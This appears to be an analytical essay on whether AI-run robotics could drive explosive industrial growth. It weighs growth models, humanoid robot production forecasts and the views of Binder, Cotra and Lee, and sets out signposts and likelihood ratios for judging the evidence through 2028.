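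Delays limit how much any of this helps. If machines could grow at a rate a when each new one started work immediately, and instead each takes L years to come into use, the actual growth rate g satisfies:

g = a × e^(−gL)

If machines could double in about 10 months with no delay, a one-year delay would raise the doubling time to 17 months. A two-year building project causes roughly that much delay, because the spending is spread over the project. If AI then made the machines twice as productive, the doubling time would fall by about a third, to 11 months, whereas without the delay it would halve to 5. A more capable AI therefore gains less from improving its machines when buildings and power plants are slow to finish, and it would have to shorten construction to get the full benefit.

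### What the calculations take for granted

Economists broadly accept that full automation would speed up growth. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of full automation and found that automating production would greatly raise the growth rate, even if people still did all the research. The dispute is about whether full automation will happen, and how soon. Binder's series says that forecasts of slow growth amount to forecasts that it won't happen.

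Binder also assumes robots that are far better value than today's. His main estimate uses a $30,000 robot that works almost continuously and replaces about four people, so its price is less than $4 for each hour of human work it does in a year. The factory robot in the earlier worked example cost $200,000 to buy and install and worked 2,500 useful hours a year, which is $80 for each hour, or about 20 times as much. Binder tests a case in which robots and computing cost ten times his main estimate, and the economy still doubles in 1.5 years at emergency hours. But a robot like the one in the worked example falls outside the range he tested. His results depend on robots first becoming much cheaper, faster and more reliable.

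AI labour would need a lot of chips. Binder assumes that one server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers. That figure relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. If AI workers needed 100 times as much computing power, the economy would have to build far more chip plants, which are among the slowest factories to bring into use.

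The input-output tables leave out tacit knowledge. They show how much electricity and equipment a chip maker buys, but not how its engineers keep tiny errors from ruining the chips. If a new automated plant spent two years learning this, its equipment would produce little in the meantime, and the 2017 figures would overstate its output. Lee and Cotra disagree about how long such learning would take, and the tables don't show that. They show that the knowledge matters most in industries with a lot of expensive equipment, where idle time costs the most.

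Binder considers a few years of slow adoption unimportant because nobody can predict AGI's arrival to within 20 years. That is reasonable when asking whether an explosion will ever happen, but less helpful for forecasts like *AI 2027*, where a delay of three or four years would change the whole scenario.

### If some tasks still need people

Automation might stop just short of being complete. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which every task is essential, so output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite amounts. For example, a factory with unlimited robot welders would eventually stop if no one could repair them.

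Binder accepts that such a limit exists but thinks it is far away. He argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Suppose 100 people share 20 equal tasks, five to each. If robots take over 19 of the tasks and all 95 people who did them move to the remaining one, it has 100 workers instead of five and can support 20 times the output.

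This works only if people can move. If a fraction m of the freed workers can do the remaining task, output can grow by a factor of:

1 + 19 × m

| Freed workers who can do the remaining task | Possible growth in output |
|---|---|
| All | 20 times |
| Half | 10.5 times |
| One in ten | 2.9 times |
| None | No growth |

Whether workers can move into the remaining jobs depends on the task. Most people could learn to carry parts to a machine or clear a jam, but few former drivers or accountants could repair chip-making equipment without years of training. Workers also have to be in the right place, as Lee points out with the mine in Chile. AI could help with training by guiding novices through repairs, and very high wages would persuade many people to relocate.

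The "one task in 20" must also account for a twentieth of working hours. If robots do 95% of the tasks but the other 5% take up half of all working hours, output can only double, even if every worker can move to the remaining tasks.

A 20-fold increase takes between four and five doublings. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then, which seems plausible if growth has given them far more robots and data. But those tasks would be the ones engineers had failed to automate for the longest time.

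An economy in which people do 5% of the work could grow explosively and still collapse if they all stopped, so an AI that depended on it might not survive without people. Fast industrial growth could therefore begin well before Cotra's self-sufficient AI was possible.

### How much of the loop robots can do today

The IFR's usual measure of automation is robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. South Korea has the highest, at more than 1,000, or about one robot for every ten workers. Robot density is useful for comparing how far countries have automated, but it is weak evidence of whether robots can reproduce themselves. A country can raise its density by adding welding robots to car plants while people still do all the maintenance. Density also changes when statisticians revise the number of workers. If a country turns out to have twice as many manufacturing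 workers as they thought, its measured density halves even though it has the same number of robots.

Factories that run without people are closer to what the loop requires. FANUC, a Japanese maker of robot arms, has used its own arms to help make new ones for more than 20 years, and some of its machining runs unattended for long stretches. But people still design the parts, repair the machines, and make the castings and chips, at other times or in other buildings. Amazon's most automated warehouses also need more maintenance staff than its other warehouses.

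XPeng says more than 80% of its line's core processes are automated, but that doesn't show how many hours of human work remain, which is what matters for the loop of robots building robots. The remaining processes could take most of the workers' time.

At 2,000 hours a year per worker, the staffing figures given earlier imply roughly 40 hours of work per robot at 1X and 100 at Agility, if both plants reach their stated output. Epoch AI's estimate for ten million robots a year implies 8 to 24 hours. No humanoid plant is known to have reached such output, so the real figures today are probably much higher.

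Most of the human work in making a robot happens outside the robot plant, so a plant with no staff would remove only a small part of it. If labour is half the cost of a $100,000 robot, as Davidson and Hadshar roughly assume for physical capital in general, that $50,000 pays for nearly 1,700 hours at $30 an hour, spread across mines, parts makers, engineering offices and the robot plant. The 40 to 100 hours at the plant would be only 2 to 6% of the total. For a $30,000 robot, they would be 8 to 20% of about 500 hours.

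Automating construction would remove much more, because construction is the largest industry in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Driverless trucks already haul ore at some mines, and moving earth on a large, fenced site is a similar job. Fitting pipes and wiring in a half-finished building is much harder, because every room is different and changes from day to day. Rivière and Denain rated eleven handling tasks, none of which was construction work. The closest, assembling furniture, was still at the early research stage.

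## What figures through 2028 would favour each view

Slow growth in robot production before 2029 would be only weak evidence against the rapid-buildout view, because Binder, Davidson and Hadshar describe how fast industry could grow once AI can run robots well at almost any job, and AI can't do that yet. Fast growth could also mislead. If companies sell 300,000 humanoids in 2028 but most of them dance, greet visitors or record training data, the sales will show how quickly factories can build humanoids, but not whether humanoids can staff a factory. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, manufacturers could build hundreds of thousands of humanoids in the near term, but the market for them is still almost entirely hypothetical.

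*AI 2027* is easier to test because it gives dates. If the world is making far fewer than a million robots a month at the end of 2028, the scenario's schedule will have been wrong. That wouldn't refute Binder's argument, because he doesn't predict when AGI will arrive.

It is uncertain when robots will become useful enough to cause a huge rise in demand, and how fast industry could then respond. The two views disagree mainly about industry's response, which nobody can observe until the demand arrives.

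### How much an observation should count

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one view over another:

likelihood ratio = chance of the observation if the rapid-buildout view is right ÷ chance of it if the hardware-paced view is right

Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If the ratio is near 1, the observation barely changes the odds, however impressive it looks.

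Suppose someone gives the rapid-buildout view a 20% chance and the hardware-paced view the other 80%, or odds of 1 to 4. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Observation at the end of 2028 | Chance if rapid-buildout is right | Chance if hardware-paced is right | Ratio | New probability of rapid buildout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies sold 300,000 humanoids that year | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 27% |
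| At least 100,000 humanoids work paid shifts and rarely need help | 30% | 3% | 10 | 71% |
| Fewer than 100,000 do | 70% | 97% | 0.72 | 15% |

The sales figure barely changes the person's estimate. Finding 100,000 reliable working robots would raise the probability from 20% to more than 60%, while failing to find them would lower it only to 15%. The drop is small because even someone who believes in rapid buildout may not expect such robots by 2028.

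### Forecasts of humanoid output

Most published forecasts cover 2026 and 2030. If output grows by the same percentage each year, the figure for 2028 is the square root of the other two multiplied together:

output in 2028 = √(output in 2026 × output in 2030)

| Forecast | 2026 | 2030 | Implied 2028 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 60,000 | 500,000 | 173,000 | 16 months |
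| Bank of America | 90,000 | 1.2 million | 329,000 | 13 months |
| Morgan Stanley, China only | 50,000 | 446,000 | 149,000 | 15 months |

TechNode reports the first forecast alongside Smart Analytics Global's shipment counts, and Reuters reports Bank of America's. Morgan Stanley's figure for 2030, reported by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), excludes robots that companies build as prototypes or for their own use. IDC expects just over 510,000 worldwide in 2030, almost the same number as Smart Analytics Global.

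Epoch AI extends the production trend instead. It assumes that the doubling time of humanoid output lengthens from six months to about nine by the end of 2027, when output reaches roughly 200,000 a year. If output went on doubling every nine months, the yearly rate at the end of 2028 would be:

200,000 × 2^(12/9) ≈ 504,000

That is the rate in December, which is higher than the number of robots made during the year. Output over all twelve months adds up to about 329,000, the same as on Bank of America's path. A headline in early 2029 could therefore give either number for the same growth.

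Bank of America's starting point already looks too high. Counterpoint Research counted over 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If the fourth quarter matched the third, the year's total would be about 54,000, and Bank of America's growth rate would bring that to 197,000 in 2028 instead of 329,000.

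Part of the gap may come from what each forecaster counts. Geekweek's *Rekord sprzedaży humanoidalnych maszyn. Roboty na każdą kieszeń* quotes an official at China's industry ministry who expects the country to build over 100,000 humanoids in 2026. It also gives an estimate of 9,000 sales worldwide by the IFR's much narrower count. Research firms' totals differ even for the first half of 2026, which is already over. They range from about 19,100 to nearly 25,000, the higher figure being IDC's, as reported in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026).

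The counts are so loose that the difference between 170,000 and 330,000 humanoids in 2028 would be weak evidence for either view. Both numbers fit the hardware-paced view, since they are small beside the five million industrial robots already in factories. Both are also far too low for *AI 2027*, whose scenario of a million robots a month is 24 times Epoch AI's rate for December 2028. Adding the roughly 750,000 industrial robots that the IFR's forecast implies for that year brings the total to only about a tenth of the scenario's rate.

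Some amateur forecasters have been more optimistic than Bank of America, whose path adds up to about 2.4 million humanoids of every kind from 2026 to 2030. In October 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus estimated that 3.47 million household humanoids would be sold before 2031, in response to a question opened in 2024 (Metaculus 2024). Only 23 people had answered, so the estimate is weak evidence that the bank is too cautious.

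### What a surge in demand would change by 2028

Epoch AI also considers what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. If production then sped up as much as it did in the wartime cases, the world would be making 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Allowing for delays at factories and reducer makers reduces the estimate to the 1.5 to 10 million mentioned earlier.

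Very little of this growth would appear in the 2028 figures. Epoch AI expects manufacturers to spend much of the first year building capacity, so shipments might look ordinary while construction sites and orders for parts multiplied. Shipment figures alone would show the change at least a year late.

The low end of Epoch AI's range would also be hard to tell from a continuation of the trend. If output is 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and doubles every nine months, it will reach 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030 without any surge in demand. Output of 2 million in 2030 would therefore fit either a surge that ran into shortages or a slight slowing of the trend. Output above 5 million would be much harder to explain without a surge.

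Growth in industrial robots distinguishes the views more clearly, because the industry is large and has grown modestly. The IFR's forecast implies growth of 7 to 9% a year until 2029, and Xinhua reports that the IFR expects 5 to 10% a year in China. Epoch AI's doubling times imply growth of about 70 to 130% a year after a surge like the wartime ones.

If installations followed the IFR's path to about 702,000 in 2027 and then grew by 70%, they would reach 1.19 million in 2028, compared with about 752,000 on the IFR's path. That difference is larger than any plausible counting error. Growth of 20 or 30% would be more ambiguous, since China's installations grew by 20% in 2025 while robots still had most of their present limits.

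The main drawback of the IFR's figures is the delay. The IFR published its 2025 figures in late September 2026, so on the same schedule its 2028 figures will appear in September 2029. A surge would show up sooner in new orders at the big robot makers.

### Claims that can fail by the end of 2027

Tesla has set the most ambitious near-term target. Musk aims to build 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year, which is three times what Bank of America's forecast implies for the whole world in 2028. If Tesla reached and held that rate, every forecast in the table above would be much too low.

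The most useful figure for Tesla will be weekly Optimus output in the last months of 2027. A poor first half would not show that Tesla had failed, because Musk told investors that output would follow an S-curve and that "the initial curve is a shallow slope", Teslarati reports. Outsiders may struggle to find the weekly figure. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Tesla published no output figure for Optimus in October 2026 and left its production capacity blank. It also reports that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that Musk expects the scarcest of them to limit how fast Tesla can build the robot.

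Forecasters doubted that Tesla would make even 1,000 humanoid robots by the end of 2027. Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024), which requires the robots to be identical and autonomous, put the chance at 33% on 31 October 2025, up from 18% on 20 October. Those forecasts were made a year before Tesla started its production line, and the chance is presumably higher now. But the line is planned to make a thousand times as many robots each year, so reaching 1,000 would be almost no evidence of how fast AI could expand industry.

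In *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, Counterpoint Research makes a more useful forecast, that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will take 72% of the humanoids installed in 2027. If about 102,000 humanoids ship that year, as on Smart Analytics Global's path, that share would be about 73,000 robots. Counterpoint Research (2026) put manufacturing and logistics at only 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026, or about 8,000 robots a year at that rate, so industrial use would have to grow ninefold to reach 73,000.

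Counterpoint's forecast was no closer to being met in the third quarter of 2026. IT之家 reports that most of the growth came from parks, shops and reception desks, while factories and warehouses were still testing whether humanoids could do the work. Counterpoint expects clearer growth at logistics firms and in the electronics and car supply chains in the first half of 2027. If industry's share is still around 20% at the end of 2027, the usual explanation, that factories are about to move from trials to large orders, will be much less plausible.

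Metaculus also has questions on when robots will be able to build things on their own. As of mid-October 2026, the median forecasts were November 2029 for IKEA furniture, February 2030 for a personal computer and August 2032 for a small house, with 16 to 32 forecasters on each question. These are good tests because the tasks require precise work with unfamiliar parts, and the furniture and computer questions count only commercially available robots. House building matters most for an industrial explosion, which would need a great deal of construction.

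All three forecast dates fall after 2028. If a robot on sale to the public could assemble furniture unaided by the end of that year, robotics would be about a year ahead of these forecasts. If no robot could, that would be consistent with the forecasts and would be little evidence against either view.

In October 2025, forecasters gave a 42% chance that a robot able to learn tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, their estimate had risen to 74%. They also give a 60% chance that some state or organisation will launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. Such a project could reproduce one condition behind the wartime growth rates, a government that pays for capacity before ordinary customers want it. An announcement alone would be weaker evidence, because governments often announce much more than they spend.

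### Eight signposts

The readings below are for the end of 2028. A dagger (†) marks a threshold that is a judgement rather than a published estimate.

| Signpost | Latest value | Would favour rapid buildout | Would favour hardware-paced growth | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids in repeat paid work | About 4,000 shipped to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026, many for trials | Over 100,000 at work, with the same customers ordering more† | Under 10,000† | Robots rented for shows or used to record data can count as "commercial" |
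| Growth in industrial robot installations | 11% in 2025 | 70% or more a year | Under 15% a year† | New car or battery plants raise sales even if robots have not improved |
| Transfer to unseen sites | Shanghai Municipal Government: about four months to set up AgiBot's first factory workstation, one or two weeks for copies | Under a week for a new kind of job in a new building† | Over three months† | Makers can choose easy sites or repeat one job |
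| Intervention rate | No regular public figures for humanoids | Under one per eight-hour shift, for six months, in several jobs† | Ten or more per shift† | Makers may leave out help from remote operators |
| Months from groundbreaking to planned output | About seven to the first robot at XPeng; no humanoid plant is known to have reached its planned rate | Under 18† | Over 36† | Weak orders can hold back a good factory, and a company can lower its target |
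| Yearly output of precision reducers | About 17 million, enough for 500,000 typical humanoids | Over four times as many† | No more than twice as many | New capacity may stand idle, and new designs may need fewer reducers |
| Cost per useful hour | No independent figures; $40 in the invented example | Under $10 in several kinds of work† | Over $30† | Subsidies, cheap leases and free help from the maker's engineers |
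| Human labour per robot made | 40 to 100 hours in the robot plant, if 1X and Agility reach their planned output | Total hours, including suppliers', halve within two years† | Total hours hardly fall† | Moving work to suppliers lowers the plant's own figure |

The threshold of 100,000 working humanoids is high but achievable. Smart Analytics Global projects that companies will ship about 335,000 humanoids from 2026 to 2028, so nearly a third of them would have to be in repeat paid work to meet it. If fewer than 10,000 are in such work by then, most early trials would have ended without large orders.

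The 18-month limit for a factory is slightly stricter than Tesla's plan, which allows about 20 months from the last car at Fremont to 20,000 robots a week. For reducers, Epoch AI considers a doubling by 2028 a reasonable minimum even without a surge in demand, so a doubling would not be evidence of rapid buildout. Four times today's reducer output would supply 2 million typical humanoids a year if robot makers bought all of it. That is far below what *AI 2027* requires, but it would show that suppliers had begun to expand at roughly the necessary speed.

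The most decisive measurements are the ones companies publish least. No independent body regularly reports how many humanoids do paid work, how often people step in, what an hour of useful work costs or how much labour goes into each robot. According to City News Service, AgiBot has proposed a unit called the "Worken", short for effective work token, to measure what robots accomplish instead of how many it ships. That is the right thing to measure, but a seller's own unit will be of little use until outsiders can check it and rivals adopt it. A simpler report would give how many robots each customer runs, how many hours they work in a month and how many hours technicians and remote operators spend on them.

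National employment figures can't fill this gap. Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, a set of forecasts about American manual jobs, quotes the forecaster Yann Rivière, who also co-wrote Epoch AI's robot estimates: "If you want to make 7M jobs disappear, you need a lot of robots." In the earlier worked example, a robot does 2,500 useful hours a year, about 1.25 times a full-time worker's hours. If all 329,000 humanoids from Bank of America's path for 2028 went to the United States and did that many useful hours, they could replace about 410,000 workers, or 6% of the seven million. A recession or new tariffs could easily hide a change that size, so robots could be close to taking over manual work before the jobs figures showed it.

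### What Cotra and Lee would watch for

Collier asked Cotra and Lee what they would expect to see in the next two to three years if self-sufficient AI were on track to arrive within ten years. Cotra would first want to know why robots lack good hands. Perhaps nobody knows how to make a good hand, or perhaps engineers could build an excellent one for $100 million but nobody would profit from it. If cost is the only problem, she expects experience and larger orders to solve it.

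She would like to see the quality of robot hands plotted alongside the number of humanoids that factories make. Production figures are available, but there is no standard measure of hand quality. AgiLink, an AgiBot spin-off, has made over 15,000 dexterous hands, and its chief executive says they are at a "tipping point" for use across many industries. Production counts don't measure how long a hand lasts or whether it can feel a loose screw. Tesla still describes the hand as the hardest part of Optimus. A useful test would measure how many hours each maker's hands work before failing under the same loads and tasks.

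On software, Cotra mentions Google DeepMind's videos of robots coping with small changes in their surroundings. She expects that ability to improve meaningfully within a couple of years, and says total stagnation would make her expect self-sufficient robots later. Physical Intelligence's later claims about new objects and new robot bodies suggest that the ability has not stagnated, though outsiders have not yet confirmed those claims. By her test, the early evidence mildly favours her view.

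Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and especially what they cost and how easily people can repair them. He says a rapid takeoff in numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were "not amazing". He was describing cheap, reliable machines that could do most tasks despite clumsy hands. Shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, which may already be a rapid takeoff in numbers alone, but robots that only work as theme-park guides wouldn't meet his description.

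Lee calls humanoids the "canary in the coal mine" because they might take over the tasks that specialised machines leave to people. If robotics improved quickly but factories made few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. If humanoids could make up a growing share of the workforce, he could imagine them making up all of it after about a decade.

Cotra accepts that the last tasks might need humanoids, but she would count any automation that took over more of the work of making and running AI. She wants researchers to map all of that work, including how much of TSMC's chip production and of power generation people do by hand and what machines already do. She also wants them to estimate how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and she would track that number over time.

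Her map would be the best single measure of self-sufficiency, and it would capture automation that humanoid counts miss. If a chip plant replaced 500 technicians with fixed machines and bought no humanoids, the map would record the change, but humanoid shipments, Lee's early-warning sign, would not. The map would take a long time to compile, though, and companies would have to reveal how their plants work. Humanoid shipments are a poorer measure, but research firms publish figures for them every few months.

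### Readings that mean more together

Multiplying likelihood ratios from figures that all reflect the same event overstates the evidence. IDC, Counterpoint Research and Smart Analytics Global each report a huge rise in humanoid shipments in early 2026, but they count many of the same AgiBot and Unitree robots. If one such report justifies a ratio of 1.5, all three justify less than 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, because the extra reports mainly make it more certain that shipments rose. Independent figures, such as those for hand durability and factory construction times, can together provide much more evidence.

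The hardware-paced view would gain most if robots became clearly useful and production still grew slowly. Suppose humanoids cost less than $15 an hour and needed one intervention per shift, and customers ordered millions of them. If reducer output had only doubled two or three years later and new plants were still producing far below their planned rate, supporters of rapid buildout could no longer blame weak demand. But if such robots appeared in late 2027, low output in 2028 would fit both views, because even in a fast buildout, most of that year would go to construction.

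Strong evidence for rapid buildout would be cheap, reliable robot work together with quick expansion in several industries at once. A company can speed up one factory by giving it the best engineers and first claim on scarce parts. Reducer makers, machine-tool suppliers and robot plants would find it much harder to all double their output within a year, but they would have to do so for industry to keep growing after the first converted car plants reached capacity.

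Some combinations of figures would mostly be a sign of bad figures. If humanoid output rose to a million a year while reducer output stayed the same, either the new robots would have to be much simpler than Epoch AI's typical humanoid or the count would have to be wrong. If robot prices halved but the hours of work in each robot did not change, the likely causes would be lower margins, cheaper materials or subsidies, none of which would bring the world closer to factories that can build themselves.

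If robots adapted well to new jobs but still needed frequent human intervention, that would point towards the pattern in Lee's history of delivery robots, in which machines start new jobs quickly and then need years of work on rare failures. If adaptation improved and interventions also became less frequent, Cotra's expectation that general-purpose models will learn from rare cases across thousands of jobs would look much stronger. Six months of records from 50 ordinary workplaces could distinguish these possibilities, unlike a single demonstration in an unfamiliar kitchen.

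A boom in industrial arms and driverless machines with few humanoids would be the hardest case to interpret. Binder could count it as a success, while Lee would expect people to remain essential for the leftover tasks. Both could be right for years, with output growing very fast and people still making the repairs. The hours of human labour per robot, counted across every supplier, would show how far growth still depended on human work. If total hours doubled along with output, industry would still be growing by hiring people, but if they fell while output doubled, machines would be replacing people faster than growth created new work for them.
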